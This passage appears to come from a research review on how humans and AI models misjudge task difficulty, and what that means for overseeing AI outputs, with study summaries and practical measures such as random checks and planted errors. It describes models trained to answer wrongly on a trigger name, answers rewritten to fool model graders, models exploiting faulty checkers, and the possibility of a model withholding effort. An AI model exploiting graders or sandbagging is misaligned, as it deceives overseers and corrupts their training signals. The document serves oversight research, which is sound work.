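Easy questions were sometimes better for training because people label them more accurately. In one experiment with college questions, training on easier questions with 10% wrong labels worked better than training on college questions with 20% wrong labels. An overseer who misjudges a question's difficulty and wrongly believes they can label it adds errors to the training data. If this happens often enough, the easy set loses its advantage.

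*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for reading answers from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared, then trained simple classifiers to detect the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best classifier learned only from easy questions without "Bob", but on hard questions with "Bob" it recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers. For addition, the researchers judged difficulty only by the size of the smaller number.

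A newer test gave less encouraging results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty from which models had solved it. They divided each benchmark into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels widened, and sometimes a trained model did worse than it had with no training.

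Human measures of difficulty had little relation to how difficult questions were for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics benchmark. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another.

Kordi and colleagues think their results differ from those of Hase and colleagues partly because questions that people find easy include some that models find hard, so a model trained on "easy" questions may have practised on a wide range of difficulty. They also used ten difficulty levels instead of two or three, which let them test larger gaps.

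The two results may therefore be compatible. Developers who rely on human labels would choose questions that people find easy, as Hase and colleagues did, and the mismatch with model difficulty might even help them. But counting on this would be risky for tasks that no person can do. Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to score their hard questions, so they could test only questions that people had labelled reliably.

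### Is a rough ranking enough?

One could object that these methods don't need accurate estimates of difficulty. An overseer choosing which outputs to check only has to do better than chance. Hase and colleagues' measures of difficulty disagreed with one another, but each identified easy questions that were useful for training. Mallen and colleagues got good results on addition with a crude measure, the size of a number. So the curse of knowledge might do little harm, at least where it makes people too optimistic without worsening their ranking of questions by difficulty. In Tullis and Feder's trivia experiments, seeing the answers even improved the ranking.

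This objection is fairly convincing for choosing what to check and which tasks to train on, but weaker for decisions that depend on how difficult a task is. A chemist who knows that one plan is harder to check than another still has to decide when to stop checking. A debate judge has to know whether they can settle the final point, and someone splitting a task has to know whether a part is simple enough to answer.

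A good ranking can also become wrong as the model changes. Suppose the easy-looking half in the first example had 10 errors and the hard-looking half had 100. The overseer checks the hard-looking half and catches 80 errors, and training eliminates those kinds of errors. On the next 1,000 similar tasks, the model makes 10 errors in the easy-looking half and 20 in the hard-looking half. After another round of checking and training, it makes 10 and 4. Checking the hard-looking half would now catch about 3 of the 14 errors, while checking the easy-looking half would catch 8.

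In practice, the shift would probably be smaller, because a model that learns to avoid a mistake on hard tasks may also stop making it on easy ones. But an overseer who never checks the half that looks easy could not notice the change, which is one reason to choose some checks at random.

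## Can AI models judge difficulty instead?

AI models do not reliably avoid the errors people make when judging how hard a task is. Models tested in 2025 underestimated how hard students would find exam questions. Models are also poor at predicting which tasks they will fail themselves, although their difficulty ratings seem to be more useful after they have attempted the task.

### Estimating what students find hard

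Exam boards usually measure a question's difficulty by trying it out on students, which is slow and expensive. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could estimate difficulty instead. The study used 4,183 questions from four exams, all with difficulty levels based on real students' results. Each of 21 models saw the questions with their correct answers and rated how hard each one was. The models also took the exams without the answers.

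In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the questions in exactly the same order as the students' results.

| Exam | Questions | Average correlation between models' ratings and student difficulty | Share of the hardest third (for students) that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 22.1% |
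| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 32.2% |

The average correlation was 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, had a correlation of 0.44. People don't clearly do better, since the judges of GCSE mathematics papers had correlations of 0.26 to 0.57, though on different questions.

The models were also poorly calibrated. The stronger models gave difficulty ratings that clustered in a narrow range and were too low, so these models overestimated what students could do. Their ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so agreement between several models is weak evidence that they are right.

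Li and colleagues then told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. If this worked, exam boards could test questions on simulated students. But the instructions typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. As a weak student, GPT-5 still got 93.9% of the medical questions right, compared with 94.6% normally. GPT-4.1 even improved on SAT reading and writing, from 88.8% to 91.5%.

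The instructions were short and gave no examples of real students' mistakes, so a model given such examples, or one trained on students' answers, might do better. Averaging GPT-5's difficulty ratings across the roles did raise their correlation with student difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this is because averaging cancels out noise, not because the model imitated students well.

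### Is this the same curse of knowledge?

Li and colleagues call these results a curse of knowledge, because models "cannot unsee the correct answers they already possess". The outcome resembles the human bias in that a strong solver overestimates weaker ones, but the study doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

The experiments on people compared estimates made with and without the answer. In this study, every model had the answer when it rated a question, so nobody knows whether the ratings would have been better without it. Failing to role-play a student is also different from misjudging difficulty, since a teacher may know exactly how many students will get a question wrong and still find it hard to answer like one of them.

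The weakest models gave the worst ratings, though they should have had an advantage if knowledge were the main obstacle. Llama 2 7B answered 43% of the questions correctly, averaged across the exams, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.04 with student difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered 91% correctly and had the highest correlation. The pattern is less clear among the strongest models, since GPT-5 answered 95% correctly but its correlation was only 0.34. These correlations measure resolution, not calibration.

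Tullis and Feder favour the explanation that people lose resolution because learning the answers removes a useful cue. This is the closest parallel to the problem with models, since a model that solves nearly everything can't use its own failures to tell which questions are hard. Even the combined failures of all 21 models would be a poor guide. Li and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty from which models had solved it, and the results had a correlation of between 0.13 and 0.39 with difficulty for students, about the same as the average model's ratings.

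### Predicting their own failures

An overseer choosing what to check needs to know where the model fails, not where students do. Li and colleagues measured how often a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. Guessing would give 50%. The models averaged 56%, and GPT-5 reached 67%. This was a rather unfair test of self-knowledge, because the models were rating exam difficulty and had been shown the correct answer.

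Akimitsu's *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested this more directly with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, and attempted the problem in separate conversations. They also attempted versions with a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer.

| Model's difficulty rating | Correct on the original problem | Correct with the red herring |
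|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% |

The correlation between ratings and success on the original problems was only −0.185. The models could pick out some of the hardest problems, but success was no more likely at a rating of 3 than at a rating of 6. An overseer who checked only the answers in the bottom row would check 17% of all answers and see about 27% of the errors, which is better than choosing at random but still misses most of them. The rows combine ratings from many models, which may use the scale differently, so one model's ratings might predict its own failures somewhat better.

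Red herrings lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points overall, yet models rated problems containing them as slightly easier, by 0.18 points out of 10. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the models didn't treat red herrings as an extra difficulty.

Accuracy fell most on the problems that models had rated easiest, which an overseer is least likely to check. This is partly because 42% of the model-problem pairings in the bottom row had no correct answers even without the red herring, so their accuracy couldn't fall. When Akimitsu excluded all such pairings, the trend weakened and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

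Models seem to assess themselves better after attempting a task. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, the effort required, their ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence ratings did. On some of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its ability higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 89% of the time. Effort ratings were the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings were best on factual recall.

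Attempting the question first may explain why these ratings were so much more informative than those in the economics study. But the 38 tasks ranged from coding to translation, and it is easier to tell a hard kind of task from an easy kind than to rank problems within one subject.

In another experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline to answer hard questions. Claude got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it first considered how much effort a question would take, it got 39% right among the questions it chose to answer, but most of those answers were still wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings before answering were informative, but it rarely acted on them, so an overseer might do better to collect the ratings and decide which answers to check.

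### Predicting difficulty from past results

Developers can also predict difficulty statistically, without asking a model for its opinion. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) used results from 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and web browsing. An agent here is a model together with the software through which it acts. They first estimated one ability score for each agent and one difficulty score for each task, using this formula:

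probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance.

The researchers then tried to predict the difficulty scores from the task descriptions alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out reasoning about each task, and smaller models measured how unpredictable each token (a word or word fragment) of that reasoning was. A regression combined these measurements with other features, such as the length of the description. This method would use about 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, compared with about 100 million for ten full attempts at each task.

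The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the difficulty scores when the regression was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. Using only the length of the description gave about 0.1. The predictions could help a developer add tasks to an existing collection, but they are weak evidence of how difficult an unfamiliar kind of task is. The scores are based on agents from 2023 to 2026, so they may not reflect how hard the tasks are for the newest model.

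A common score for such predictions, the AUC, makes them look much better than they are. It measures how often a method gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5. Because the two attempts may come from different agents, a method can score well just by predicting more success for stronger agents.

Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, a weak one solves 20, and a method predicts that every task is equally hard. The strong agent has 80 of the 100 successes, and the weak one has 80 of the 100 failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one 64% of the time. The reverse happens 4% of the time, and the other 32% are ties, which count as half. The method therefore gets an AUC of 0.80, although it uses no information about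 the tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer found the same problem in their data. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though this method can't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. An overseer choosing among one model's answers needs to make that distinction, so a rank correlation within each benchmark is the better test.

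A large gap between predicted and actual difficulty can be a sign that the task is flawed. Agents solved one programming task only 9% of the time, although the regression had predicted roughly average difficulty. An OpenAI audit had already found that the task's description left out necessary information. An overseer who sees such a gap should suspect the task before concluding that the model is weak or withholding effort. The researchers give only two examples of this kind, so nobody yet knows how often the method would wrongly flag a sound task.

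### When reference answers mislead a model

Developers often use models as graders too, and give them a reference answer or a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that studied exams, found that this material can both help and mislead the models.

Researchers gave six models pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task and checked whether each model scored the better answer higher. When given a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 improved its accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0%, and the other five models also improved. The researchers then had another model rewrite the weaker answer in each pair to exploit the reference, for example by copying its structure or key words, without changing the weaker answer's meaning. On these pairs, having the reference lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

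Further tests used olympiad mathematics, creative writing and role-playing. In mathematics, when a solution imitated the style of the official one, with phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be", graders missed errors they had previously found. Graders also favoured answers that followed the reference's approach, even when that approach was unsuitable. They did so even when the reference was entirely correct. Rubrics caused other problems, such as leading graders to overlook qualities the rubric didn't mention.

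The rewritten answers were deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how often ordinary answers mislead a grader. But a model in training could discover the same weakness, as the small models did when they learned to exploit faulty checkers.

Despite the paper's title, this differs from the usual curse of knowledge, because the graders were judging the quality of an answer, not what someone else knows. It is closer to a chemist marking down a sound synthesis because it starts from a different bond than the reference.

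### Judging research proposals

Some work has no reference answer. A person choosing between two research proposals has to judge how important each one is and how likely it is to succeed, which depends partly on its difficulty. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They still often disagreed, so the test uses only 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first, favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the first researcher 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected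 from guessing.

The models near 50% included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But all of them scored below the 77% estimated for researchers.

Supplied material seems to have misled these models too. Each proposal responded to a motivating question, and the instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well it answered that question. The models often focused on that anyway. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals had the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

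*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' opinions, not whether the proposed research would succeed. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering. More time might improve both, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing power. It could see the results of each experiment before designing the next, whereas the models in *TASTE* had to judge untested plans.

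## What makes difficulty judgements more accurate?

New information about what other people know improves judgements of difficulty more reliably than extra effort does. In most experiments, the curse of knowledge was just as strong when people were warned about it, had to justify their judgements, or were told to take the other person's view. Feedback helped, but people may have learned only how to answer one kind of question. Overseers would therefore probably gain more from measuring difficulty, or from scoring their own predictions, than from trying to be less biased.

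### Warnings, incentives and explanations

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the bias and ask them to avoid it. Tullis and Feder cite Pohl and Hell's *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996) as evidence that explicit warnings fail. Hom's instruction to ignore the answers to anagrams also made no difference.

People who hear such a warning still don't know how much to adjust their estimates, because the right correction was about 10 percentage points for the trivia questions but 38 for the hidden changes.

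Paying people for accuracy isn't a reliable remedy, since the students in Camerer and colleagues' experiment earned money for accurate estimates and were still biased. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, tried a different kind of pressure on auditors and MBA students, who had to justify their judgements to others. (Tullis and Feder describe Kennedy's test as one of rewards and punishments, but it was about justification.)

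Kennedy expected this to reduce biases that come from saving effort, such as giving too much weight to the latest evidence, but not the curse of knowledge, because extra effort doesn't remove an answer from memory. As predicted, the MBA students stopped overweighting the latest evidence, and the curse of knowledge was no weaker in either group. The auditors had not overweighted the latest evidence in the first place.

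Effort may still matter when people are in a hurry. Nicholas Epley and colleagues found in 2004 that people under time pressure were more likely to assume that someone else would interpret a message as they did. In another experiment, paying people for accuracy lowered their estimates of how many peers could tell two similar colas apart. A chemist who has ten minutes to rate a plan might therefore be less biased if given twenty.

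One of Kennedy's measures did work in an experiment published in 1995. The curse of knowledge disappeared when people explained why a particular outcome might not occur. This fits Kennedy's theory, since the explanation gives people something new to think about besides the outcome they know. A chemist could do the same by writing down why a competent planner might have started from a different bond. However, this is only one experiment, and reading someone else's arguments may not have the same effect. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people who read a model's arguments for both answers became more sceptical, but not significantly more accurate overall.

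The evidence on experience is mixed. In *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement*, Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001) asked auditors at a large Sydney firm to evaluate a company's internal controls. Those with more relevant experience were less biased. But Kennedy found a significant bias among professional auditors as well as students, so professional experience alone does not remove it.

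### Taking the other person's view

Asking people to imagine what someone else knows seems like a more direct remedy. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (2020).

In the first, more than 200 employees of a Dutch banking company read about Tom, who sends messages to his colleague June. In one story, Tom tries a restaurant that June recommended and tells June it was "marvelous, just marvelous". Some participants knew that the meal had been poor, and so knew that Tom was being sarcastic. June didn't know this and had no reason to suspect sarcasm. Participants rated how June would take the message, from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic).

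Half of the participants first did an exercise in taking June's point of view. They read about June's love of climbing and animals, and then chose, for example, which staff outing June would prefer. The exercise didn't help. Participants who didn't do it gave an average rating of 3.06 when they knew Tom's experience had been bad and 2.17 when they knew it had been good. Those who did it gave average ratings of 3.08 and 2.05.

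That exercise had nothing to do with what June knew about the restaurant, so it was a fairly weak test. In the second experiment, participants first had to state what the recipient of each message knew about Tom's experience, and the researchers corrected any wrong answers. When participants then judged how the recipient would take the message, they still expected recipients to notice the sarcasm. An overseer who remembers that the model never saw the reference answer may likewise find it hard to imagine the problem without that answer.

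### Does feedback carry over to new cases?

Damen and colleagues used similar stories in their 2021 study of feedback, with 142 Dutch students. In one, Eileen asks Tom to report on a dance class. The participants learn that the instructor wasted the whole lesson on paperwork, and then hear Tom's voicemail, which praises the class. Eileen has no reason to think Tom is being sarcastic.

The students judged how Eileen would take the message, read a short text, and judged again. For one group, the text described how right or wrong their first judgement was (accuracy feedback). For another, it continued the story, with Eileen cycling home to look for her dancing shoes (narrative feedback). A third group read a continuation that didn't reveal what Eileen thought. Each student read 12 stories, and Tom was sarcastic in half of them. The table shows the average ratings for the sarcastic stories, where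 1 was the correct answer and 7 the most biased.

| | No feedback | Accuracy feedback | Narrative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement of each story | 4.34 | 2.68 | 3.91 |
| Second judgement of the same story | 3.84 | 1.80 | 1.58 |

Eileen's search for the dancing shoes gives away the answer, so the strong results for narrative feedback on second judgements are weak evidence of learning. First judgements are a better test, because the students made most of them after feedback on earlier stories. Students who received narrative feedback did not do significantly better on these than students who received none. Only accuracy feedback helped with new stories. Damen and colleagues also reported in 2019 that feedback made readers more accurate on later stories.

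The claim in the study's abstract that only narrative feedback reduced the bias refers to second judgements. After accuracy feedback, students still gave a higher rating when they knew Tom was being sarcastic (1.79) than when they knew he was sincere (1.37). After narrative feedback, the two ratings were the same.

Students may not have become better at seeing another person's view, even though they improved on new stories. The correct answer was "sincere" every time, so a student could do well by learning to give low ratings. Damen and colleagues also suspect that accuracy feedback mainly taught people how to do the task. An overseer who repeatedly hears that their estimates are too optimistic could similarly lower all of them by the same amount, which would improve calibration but not resolution.

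Feedback had mixed results in other experiments. It didn't help people estimate earnings forecasts in Camerer and colleagues' study, but participants in Loewenstein and colleagues' study learned from it whose guesses to trust.

Longer training may do more. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, tested training against three biases, including social projection, the tendency to assume that others are like oneself. Some of the 277 participants watched a 30-minute video, some played an educational game for about an hour, some watched someone else play it, and a control group only took a short break. Watching the game reduced the biases more than practice on the test questions alone did. The tests before and after training used different questions, so people didn't simply memorise answers.

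Yoon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which improvements from such training lasted up to three months. But social projection is broader than the curse of knowledge. The game also combined explanations, examples, practice and personal feedback, so we can't tell which of these helped. Nobody seems to have tested whether this training improves judgements of which tasks are hard for a model.

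### Practical measures for overseers

The table lists measures that overseers could use. "Borrowed" means that the evidence comes from other settings.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the model's failure rate on a sample of tasks | Tested in oversight | Thorough checks, repeated for each new model |
| Keep some checks random | Borrowed, from statistical sampling | Time spent on outputs that look safe |
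| Record a prediction before each check and score it | Borrowed, from feedback experiments | Seconds per output, plus the cost of settling each case |
| Attempt the task before reading the output | Borrowed, from trivia, puzzles and auditing | Anything from minutes to months per task |
| Pool overseers with different knowledge | Only proposed | Several people's time for each output |
| Weight ratings by confidence | Only proposed | A record of how accurate each overseer has been |
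| Plant errors to see how many overseers catch | Tested in oversight as a measure of detection | Experts' time to write the errors and remove them afterwards |

### Measuring instead of guessing

An overseer who wants to know how often a model fails at a kind of task can check a random sample thoroughly. If 6 of 60 outputs contain an error, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 20%. If 30 of 300 do, the interval narrows to between 7% and 14%. Researchers routinely measure models this way. The curse of knowledge has little influence on the result because nobody has to guess how hard the tasks were.

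This can take a long time. The annotators in Pandit and colleagues' study needed at least two and a half hours for each mathematical proof. At that pace, the smaller sample would take 150 hours and the larger one 750. The result also applies only to that model and that kind of task. Statistical predictions from task descriptions take less work, but they are weak for unfamiliar kinds of task.

Random checks are also useful after an overseer has decided which outputs look risky, because training can change where the errors are. Suppose an overseer checks 50 randomly chosen easy-looking outputs and has an 80% chance of catching the flaw in each flawed one. If 10% of the easy-looking outputs are flawed, the overseer has a 98% chance of finding at least one flaw. If only 2% are flawed, the chance is 55%. So a few random checks can reveal that easy-looking outputs have become risky, but finding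 no flaws is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Predicting before looking

An overseer can also write down the chance that an output is flawed before checking it, and later score the prediction. The written record matters because people misremember their earlier estimates once they know what happened, as they did after President Nixon's visit to the USSR.

One way to score predictions is to count a flawed plan as 1 and a sound one as 0, then average the squared differences between predictions and outcomes, so lower scores are better. Suppose 30 of 100 plans are flawed, and 25 of them are among the 50 plans that use enzymes.

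| Overseer's predictions | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 10% for every plan | 0.25 |
| 30% for every plan | 0.21 |
| 50% for plans with enzymes, 10% for the rest | 0.17 |

An overseer who starts with the first set of predictions could reach the second just by learning that their predictions are too optimistic, but to reach the third they would have to learn which plans are risky. Overseers should therefore compare predictions with results separately for different kinds of plan, since a single overall score would hide the difference.

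Attempting the task before reading the output gives an overseer some direct experience of its difficulty. But in experiments by Tullis and Feder, a first attempt didn't protect people who made their estimates after seeing the answer. In the first round, seeing the answer raised estimates by about 6 percentage points whether or not people had tried to answer first. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an overseer should record an estimate after the attempt and before reading the model's answer.

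Trying a task can also mislead people who succeed at it, as it did the students who spotted a hidden change for themselves. Success is therefore weaker evidence that a task is easy than it seems.

A full attempt at a hard problem may take too long, but an overseer can still make some judgements in advance. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* describes an experiment in which some auditors had to evaluate the weaknesses of a rough check before they calculated its result. These auditors gave the check less credit than others did. Graduate auditing students did not benefit, possibly because they knew too little about what makes such a check precise. Before doing a quick check of a plan, a chemist could similarly list what the check would miss and note which step ought to be hardest.

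### Combining several overseers

In its research agenda on human supervision, UK AISI asks whether pooling several people's ratings would produce better training signals for models. Pooling reduces random errors, but not errors that all the raters share.

Suppose three chemists have all seen the reference answers, and each overestimates a model's chance of success by 20 percentage points on average. Each chemist's error also varies from plan to plan, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If these variations are independent, averaging the three estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 9 points, which improves resolution, but the result is still 20 points too high on average. If one of the chemists had not seen the answers and had no such bias, the average overestimate would fall to about 13 points.

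It should therefore help to include people whose errors are likely to differ, such as someone who learned the subject recently or hasn't seen the reference answer. The market in Camerer and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that combining judgements can work, although all the traders knew the true earnings.

UK AISI also asks whether raters should discuss their preferences before they give a rating. It notes that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy. But discussion could also spread one confident person's mistake, so recording each person's rating beforehand would be sensible.

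Developers could also use raters' confidence, giving less weight to individual ratings that a rater is unsure about, or to all ratings from people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Suppose two raters think a plan is sound and are each 60% sure, while a third is 90% sure that it is flawed. A majority vote would accept the plan. If sound and flawed plans are equally common, the raters' errors are independent, and their stated confidence is accurate, there is an 80% chance that the plan is flawed. But if the third rater is right only 60% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, there is a 60% chance that the plan is sound.

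Weighting ratings by confidence works only if developers know how far to trust each person's confidence. This matters particularly with the curse of knowledge, because people who have seen an answer can be both more biased and more confident. Scoring each person's predictions against actual results would show how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

UK AISI also raises the question of how long raters should spend on each rating. More time could improve each one, but raters would then produce fewer. Ideally, people would decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is so hard that more thought won't help. To do that, they have to recognise how hard the choice is, and someone with an expert blind spot may not.

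### Planting errors

Developers can estimate how many errors overseers miss by planting some. Suppose someone adds 50 errors to a set of outputs, and overseers catch 20 of them. The detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. The overseers also find 30 real errors in the outputs they check. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, then:

real errors present = real errors found / detection rate = 30 / 0.40 = 75

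About 45 real errors would therefore remain. The two ends of the interval for the detection rate give a range of roughly 56 to 109 real errors in total. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because overseers with a 40% detection rate won't find exactly 40% of the real errors every time.

The method depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If overseers catch 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, the 30 real errors they found imply a total of 150, twice the original estimate. In Dong and colleagues' study, raters caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. At those rates, the same 30 would imply about 103 and 55 real errors, respectively.

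The person who plants the errors is in a poor position to judge how hard they are to find, because they know where each one is. An error that looks obvious to them may be very hard for a reader to spot. Someone who wants to plant errors of moderate difficulty could therefore make them too subtle, which would make the overseers seem worse than they are. But people can plant only the kinds of mistake they think of. If the model makes stranger ones, or training has already removed the errors that raters notice, the real errors may be harder to find than the planted ones.

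Reusing real errors from the model's earlier outputs would make the test more realistic, although it would include only errors that someone had managed to find. It would also help if the difficulty ratings came from people who weren't told where the errors were.

Another way to estimate the number of errors is to have two overseers check the same outputs independently. If one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 12 in common, the second has found 40% of the first one's errors. If the second also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 60 in total. This method doesn't require planting errors, but the estimate will be too low if some errors are easy for both overseers and others are hard for both.

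### When nobody can establish the right answer

UK AISI's agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if it isn't clear at the time of rating. Several of these measures work only if someone establishes that quality. Without a known right answer, an overseer can't count a model's failures or score predictions, and a random check may not reveal whether the output was wrong. Developers can still combine ratings or weight them by confidence, but they can't tell whether doing so made the ratings more accurate.

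Planted errors are a partial exception. Whoever changed a step knows what they changed, so they can measure how often overseers notice such changes, even in work that nobody fully understands. But in such work nobody can confirm which of the other errors overseers report are real, so the calculation of how many remain no longer works. If the original step was already wrong, even the planted error may be hard to define.

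Overseers can attempt the task themselves, explain why the answer might be wrong, and look for inconsistencies. UK AISI proposes experiments with people to test whether small changes to an oversight method's inputs produce large changes in its results. Researchers could test difficulty judgements in the same way by showing overseers a plan twice, with only the wording changed. If the two difficulty estimates differ greatly, at least one must be wrong, but estimates that agree may both be wrong in the same way.

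Sometimes the right answer becomes available only later. A chemist who can't tell from a plan whether an enzyme will accept a molecule can record a prediction and score it after someone runs the reaction.
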